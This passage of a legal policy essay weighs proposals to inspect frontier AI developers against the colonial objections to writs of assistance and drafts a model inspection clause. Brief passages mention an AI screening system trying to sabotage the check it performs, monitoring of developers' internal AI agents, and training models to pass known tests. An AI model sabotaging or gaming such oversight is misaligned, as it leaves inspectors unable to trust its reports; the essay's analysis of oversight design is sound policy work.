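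The hardest issue is how much suspicion the European Commission needs before it inspects. In competition cases, it must have serious signs of a breach. Article 92 lets it investigate a systemic risk even when there may have been no breach, so a court could not apply the same test. The court would probably ask whether officials had a real reason to worry about the particular model, but no EU court has yet decided this.

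### Permission first or review afterwards?

| Power | Prior permission from a judge? | What officials need | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: search for evidence of a crime | Yes, unless it is not feasible | Reasonable grounds, sworn on oath | A court can exclude the evidence |
| Canada: inspection of a regulated business | Often not | A law allowing it, and a regulatory purpose | A court can find the inspection unreasonable |
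| Britain: customs writ | No, but only if there is no time for a warrant | Reasonable suspicion | A court can review the search |
| Britain: data protection inspection | No | A written notice | A tribunal, usually before the company must comply |
| EU: competition inspection of a business | Not required by EU law | Serious signs of a breach, and a reasoned decision | EU courts review law and facts |
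| EU: evaluation of an AI model | No | A reasoned decision | EU courts can annul the decision or change the fine |

Britain's data protection law comes closest to American precompliance review. In the EU, a developer can ask a judge to suspend a demand, but the demand stays in force unless the judge agrees.

It is hard to tell whether the systems without prior permission led to more abuse. The evidence on Canada's writs is thin because the police reviewed their own searches. The most notorious drug raid of the period, in which police strip-searched people at a tavern in Fort Erie in 1974, is not evidence against the writs, because police made such searches under a separate power to enter places other than homes without a warrant. The EU has better evidence of officials overstepping because, in *Deutsche Bahn*, its courts could compare what the inspectors did with a written decision.

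Later review also protects some people better than others. Deutsche Bahn knew about the inspection and could afford to contest it in court for four years. A frontier developer is in the same position, but a user whose conversations an evaluator has read is not. Even the developer would struggle to challenge an inspection if the European Commission had made it switch off its logs. The Commission could reduce this problem by keeping a full log of its own and giving it to the court in any dispute, but its rules do not require it to keep one.

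## Which parts of the colonial objection apply to AI inspection?

American lawyers still compare new search powers to writs of assistance, usually when the government wants people's location history. Nobody appears to have published the same argument about inspecting AI developers. Some of what James Otis said against the writs in 1761 applies to a developer's logs at least as well as it applied to a merchant's cellar. The comparison has obvious weaknesses, though, since an AI company is not a house and a catastrophe is much worse than smuggling.

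### Who uses the comparison today?

The most direct recent example comes from the dispute over trackers on Maine lobster boats. In April 2026 the Liberty Justice Center (2026), a public-interest law firm, told the Supreme Court that constant tracking was more invasive than the writs. It argued that a customs officer could board a ship repeatedly but left each time, while the tracker in effect keeps the state on board. The firm also thought it perverse that police need a warrant for detailed records of a suspect's movements while a state agency can permanently track a fisherman whom nobody suspects.

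The firm took its quotations of Otis from *Boyd v. United States* (1886), in which the Supreme Court praised his speech. The words come from John Adams's fuller version of the speech, not his courtroom notes. *Boyd* was a customs case about business records. The government made importers produce an invoice for plate glass, and the Court held that this was an unreasonable search even though no officer had entered their premises. Later decisions, including *Oklahoma Press*, abandoned much of that protection.

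Okello Chatrie's lawyers also used the comparison in the geofence case, describing the writs as tools that let the government "search first and develop suspicions later" (quoted in Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case*, 2026). In a separate case, the federal appeals court in New Orleans had ruled that geofence warrants were "general warrants categorically prohibited by the Fourth Amendment", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Samuel's law review article *The New Writs of Assistance* (2018) had already borrowed the name.

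Writers on AI and the Fourth Amendment have mostly worried about officials using AI to search people. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) are both about this.

Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025) is the closest work to an analysis of AI inspection. It considers laws that would make cloud companies report customers' training runs. Lu thinks the government could demand figures such as the processing power a customer used, but that demanding encrypted training data might be an unconstitutional search. The argument relies on modern cases about encryption and private searches. Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025) surveys the constitutional risks of licensing AI models and classifying AI research. It covers the First and Fourteenth Amendments and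 administrative law, but not the Fourth Amendment.

One likely reason for the gap is that no American law yet lets officials enter an AI developer's offices, so nobody has needed to challenge one in court. Some of the companies that could sue have also been asking for more outside scrutiny.

### AI companies are not homes

Otis based his complaints on the privacy of the home, which inspecting an AI developer's office would not invade. Companies also expect visits from auditors and tax officials. If Davies is right, houses were the only buildings the Fourth Amendment originally protected.

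The writs covered shops and warehouses as well as houses, and the people who challenged them in 1761 were merchants. In 1789 the first Congress required customs officers to swear to their suspicions before searching either a store or a house. Most of Otis's complaints apply to any kind of building; for example, an officer who never has to explain a search can abuse that power in a server hall too.

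The difference between a home and a company is a good reason to let inspectors visit without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing, but a much weaker reason to let them set the limits of their own inspections.

### The law would cover only a few firms

A writ of assistance exposed every building in the province to search. The FRONTIER Act's strictest rules would apply to "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, as Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, put it in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws should generally work this way, covering large developers instead of particular models or uses. Under such a law, Congress would decide whom to inspect, and an inspector could not single out a householder.

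But naming a company does not limit what an inspector reads inside it. The warrant against John Entick named him and still let the king's messengers take all his books and papers. Regulating the whole company instead of individual models could make this problem worse, because an inspector could then justify opening almost any file. An inspector checking one model has little reason to open files about another.

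An agency that oversees only a few firms can also watch each one more closely. With five developers, it could keep inspectors in all of them permanently, whereas Boston's customs officers could not have searched every house each week.

The regulator's best answer is that inspectors cannot name a file before they know it exists. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators eventually to look across a wide range of a developer's work to find "unknown unknowns". This is a fair reason not to make inspectors list every document in advance, but a law can instead name the kinds of systems and records they may examine. A power to examine "the monitoring of internal AI agents" would have covered the flaw that METR's tester found at Anthropic, without giving inspectors access to the company's personnel files or its customers' chats.

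### Mass death is worse than smuggling

The best argument against the comparison is that AI inspection concerns much greater harms. The customs officers at Daniel Malcom's house were looking for untaxed brandy and wine, while the FRONTIER Act, like California's law, addresses catastrophes that could kill dozens of people at once. Otis accepted that the privacy of the house could give way to "great public Necessity", so he might have accepted some inspection of frontier AI.

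Jeremiah Gridley also defended the writs on grounds of national safety. Otis replied that necessity could justify a search, but it could not justify letting the officer choose which house to search.

The same reply works for AI. The danger of a catastrophe is a reason the government might inspect a company before anything has gone wrong. But letting inspectors use what they find in an unrelated prosecution, or copy material without accounting for it, does not make a catastrophe less likely, so the danger does not justify either.

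Supporters of blanket access could answer that speed matters more in AI, because someone could steal a model's weights while an inspector waited for a judge. That risk is a good reason for an emergency exception. But frontier models may be dangerous every day for years, and if that alone counted as an emergency, the exception would always apply.

### Congress is elected

The colonists elected nobody to the Parliament that authorized the writs, but Americans elect the Congress that would authorize AI inspections. AI developers also have unusually good access to Congress, and Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own. If inspections went too far, Congress could narrow or repeal the law.

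However, the complaint about the writs went beyond representation. In November 1761 Otis argued that they were unconstitutional even in England, and John Wilkes and John Entick were Englishmen suing English officials. Americans later wrote the Fourth Amendment to restrain a government they themselves would elect.

Elections also check laws better than they check individual searches. Voters might learn that Congress had renewed an inspection programme, but they would probably never hear that an inspector had spent a month reading one company's messages. An expiry date in the law helps because Congress has to vote again, but somebody else has to supervise the inspector between votes.

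### The logs hold other people's papers

Hundreds of millions of people use AI models every day, and some become emotionally attached to them, according to *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026). The digital-rights group EFF compares a chat thread to a handwritten diary and says the government needs a warrant to read one. The law firm Perkins Coie calls the question open, although the lawyers on a panel it describes agreed with EFF. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Chatrie* strengthens their position.

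Criminal investigators had served a warrant on OpenAI by October 2025. It would be strange if a safety inspector with no suspect could read conversations that a detective needs a warrant to see.

Officials also tend to use such records more once they know they can get them. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, as the Supreme Court noted in *Chatrie*.

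A regulator could reply that it does not need to read the public's conversations. To find out whether a company controls its own models, an inspector mostly needs the logs of the company's internal agents. If she needs information from users' chats, software could search them and show her only the relevant results. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests a similar way to detect banned research, in which an AI system would screen code, experiment logs and documents and report only possible violations. But according to the paper, outsiders would struggle to confirm that the screening happened every time, and someone might trick the AI doing it. The AI might also try to sabotage the check.

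Screening with software does not remove the legal problem either. Lu describes how appeals courts disagree about images of child abuse that a company's software had flagged but no employee had looked at. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits held that officials who opened such material went further than the company's own search, while the Fifth and Sixth Circuits held that they did not. An inspector who opened a conversation that only a machine had read might face the same dispute.

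The protection of private papers is therefore the part of the colonial objection that applies most strongly to AI. Keeping users' conversations out of routine inspections would answer most of it.

### Inspectors could punish companies they dislike

Otis's story about Ware and Justice Walley concerned officials who might use searches to harass people, as did the Supreme Court's ruling in *Patel*. AI developers have reason to worry about this too, because there are so few of them and the Commerce Department has already made one withdraw its best models.

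Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of one developer at any time without ordering any for its rivals. The official would need a reason that the bill recognizes, but one such reason, "significant changes in risk," could apply to a frontier company in most months.

Developers can defend themselves better than Walley could. They have lawyers and press attention, and the First Amendment forbids officials from punishing a company for criticizing the government. But a lawsuit takes time, and Leicht doubts that companies that are going public would risk one.

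A more complete answer is to monitor every company in the same way, so that no official chooses a target. The First Circuit viewed the lobster trackers favorably partly for this reason. The Manhattan Institute (2026), a policy research group that supported the lobstermen, concedes that automatic tracking reduces officers' discretion but objects that a search that never stops has no limits. The Supreme Court's inspection cases all involved separate visits to particular premises, and since the founding, officials have regulated ships by boarding them to check their papers and cargo.

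A writ gave an officer free choice for a very long time, so Otis could attack both features. With AI, fixing one can make the other worse. If every data centre had a meter, officials couldn't single out a company for revenge, but the meters would run constantly. Whether that is acceptable depends on what they record. Lu's distinction is useful here, because a running total of computing power reveals far less than a company's training data.

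### How four schemes compare with a writ

The table tests the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, administrative warrants and two hypothetical schemes against six features of the writs that Otis attacked. The hypothetical schemes are:

- A blanket clause would let anyone the regulator chose enter a frontier developer's premises at any time and examine anything relevant to safety.
- A resident inspector would be a government official with a desk at the company and a defined remit.

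The resident's remit would cover the three subjects Charnock and colleagues recommend for private evaluators: how a company monitors its internal agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models behave as intended.

| Otis's complaint | Blanket clause | FRONTIER Act verifiers | Administrative warrants | Resident inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It names no place | Applies | Partly applies: one developer, but anything reasonably necessary | Met: the warrant names the site and records | Partly applies: one developer and three subjects |
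| It needs no sworn grounds | Applies | Applies | Partly applies: an oath that the visit is due, but no suspicion | Applies |
| The officer decides what to search | Applies | Partly applies: the government approves the methods in advance | Met: the judge checks the plan and sets limits | Partly applies: free choice within the remit |
| It has no expiry | Applies | Applies: assessment is ongoing | Met: the warrant ends | Applies, unless the law limits the posting |
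| Nobody reports to a court | Applies | Partly applies: a report to the government and the developer at least every six months | Met, if the law requires a return | Partly applies: regular reports, but not to a court |
| Deputies can use it | Applies | Partly applies: subcontractors must follow the same rules | Met, if the warrant names the inspectors | Partly applies: known staff, but software may do much of the reading |

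In the table, administrative warrants resemble a writ least, partly because several of Otis's complaints were that the writ lacked the features of a proper warrant. Schemes that resemble a writ less may also catch fewer violations.

None of the four requires sworn suspicion of the particular company. The 1791 excise also let officers inspect registered distilleries without an oath, so this matters less than it first appears. Federal law on controlled drugs offers a compromise. To get a warrant to inspect a drug maker or pharmacy, an official must swear an oath but only has to show a valid public interest in enforcing the law there.

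The lack of an expiry date is harder to excuse. In the lobster case, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, argued that an exception to the warrant requirement cannot authorize a search that no warrant could. A federal warrant for a tracking device lasts at most 45 days and a Maine one 60 days, but the lobstermen's trackers run indefinitely. By the same reasoning, a resident inspector should not be stationed at an AI developer indefinitely. Strictly applied, this argument would also count against the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, which goes too far. But nuclear plants accept those inspectors in return for a licence, which AI developers have not received.

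Cato also argued that when the government makes a lobsterman carry its device, it seizes his boat as well as searching it. A developer could make the same claim about its servers if a law forced it to install monitoring equipment in them.

Otis complained that a writ let menial servants search houses. The FRONTIER Act, in the text before the U.S. Congress, handles human deputies fairly well. A subcontractor has the same duties of confidentiality and independence as the verifier that hired it, and the verifier remains responsible for the whole assessment. But an inspector may now delegate work to software. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An AI agent can read far more than a servant could, and the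 bill does not require a verifier to name the agents it uses.

### A model clause

The following clause would deal with each of Otis's complaints. It assumes that developers must register the offices and data centres where they build or run frontier models.

1. An inspector may enter only a registered site. She may examine only computing equipment, the security of model weights, and the controls, tests and logs of AI agents that the developer uses internally.
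2. Before an inspection, the agency must swear to a judge that the site is due for a visit under its inspection plan, or swear to facts that justify an extra visit. The judge may issue a warrant without telling the developer.
3. The plan must apply the same criteria to every developer. The warrant must state which site, systems and records the inspector may examine, and when.
4. A warrant for a visit lasts ten days. A warrant for a resident inspector lasts six months, and a judge may renew it only if the agency shows a continuing need.
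5. Within ten days of a visit, and every three months during a resident posting, the inspector must give the court and the developer a list of the systems she examined, the records she copied and the people who took part.
6. Only people whom the warrant names may inspect. They must disclose any software that reads records for them, and a person must check its findings before the agency acts on them.
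7. Nobody may read users' conversations without a separate warrant based on probable cause. The agency may use what it learns only to enforce AI safety law, unless a judge allows another use.
8. The developer may ask the judge to narrow any demand. It must preserve the material in the meantime, but owes no penalty until the judge rules.
9. An inspector may act without a warrant if waiting would risk death, serious injury, the theft of model weights or the destruction of evidence. She must justify this to a judge within 24 hours.

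The six-month warrant in paragraph 4 would be unusual because inspection warrants normally cover short visits. A court that agreed with the Manhattan Institute might refuse to treat six months inside a company as one inspection. The agency would then need a series of shorter warrants, or Congress would have to make inspection a condition of a licence.

### What the safeguards would cost

Limiting inspectors to registered sites would give a dishonest developer a reason to move its riskiest work to an unregistered site. A full AI statute would need a rule like the one in the 1791 excise, which allowed special warrants for unregistered places. Thieves could also use the register to find buildings that might hold model weights. The agency could keep those locations secret, but the public would then know less about where inspections happen.

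Going to a judge would usually take little time if one were always on call. The bigger drawback is that the judge and court staff would learn about a planned visit, and perhaps the name of an employee who had reported a problem. The judge could seal the name, but a nervous employee might still keep quiet. Routine visits under the plan would not need an informer.

Treating every developer alike would make the inspections fairer but more predictable. The agency could reduce this tradeoff by publishing its criteria and choosing the dates at random. It would still waste some visits on well-run companies, as the factory inspection experiment in Gujarat suggests.

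Expiry dates would interrupt a resident inspector's work. She might need weeks to learn how a company's systems fit together, and a developer that expected her to leave soon could delay answering her requests. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because AI changes quickly. A renewal hearing every six months would preserve most of the continuity, but it would take staff away from the inspection.

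The report to the court would compromise secrecy the most. A list of the systems an inspector examined might show an attacker where a company was weak, and filing it would create another copy for thieves to look for. The developer would also learn which tests the inspector used and could train its next model to pass them. The judge could seal the list, and the inspector could describe a test without revealing its questions while she was still using it. A sealed report would protect the tests and still leave a record that a judge could check, unlike the European Commission's power to make a developer switch off its logging.

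Inspectors would take longest to check software's findings by hand after a major incident, when they have the most logs to read and the least time. Congress could let the agency ask a developer to pause a dangerous system before anyone had finished checking, as long as a person reviewed the evidence soon afterwards.

With the extra protection for users' conversations, inspectors would sometimes miss a person using a chatbot to plan an attack. The developer could still report an emergency itself, and the police could get a warrant. Inspectors would also learn less about how people misuse models, and would have to rely on the developer's statistics or their own tests.

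Letting a developer challenge a demand before any fine begins could delay an inspection by months if the courts were slow. Requiring the judge to decide within a few days would reduce that delay. The duty to preserve records would stop the developer from deleting them in the meantime, but the developer could still release a model before the judge ruled.

The emergency power would save time when it mattered most, but officials would also be more tempted to stretch it than any other provision. An inspector who called every visit an emergency could search for a day at a time without anyone's permission. If the judge found no real emergency, she could order the agency to destroy whatever it had copied, even if that included evidence of a serious danger.
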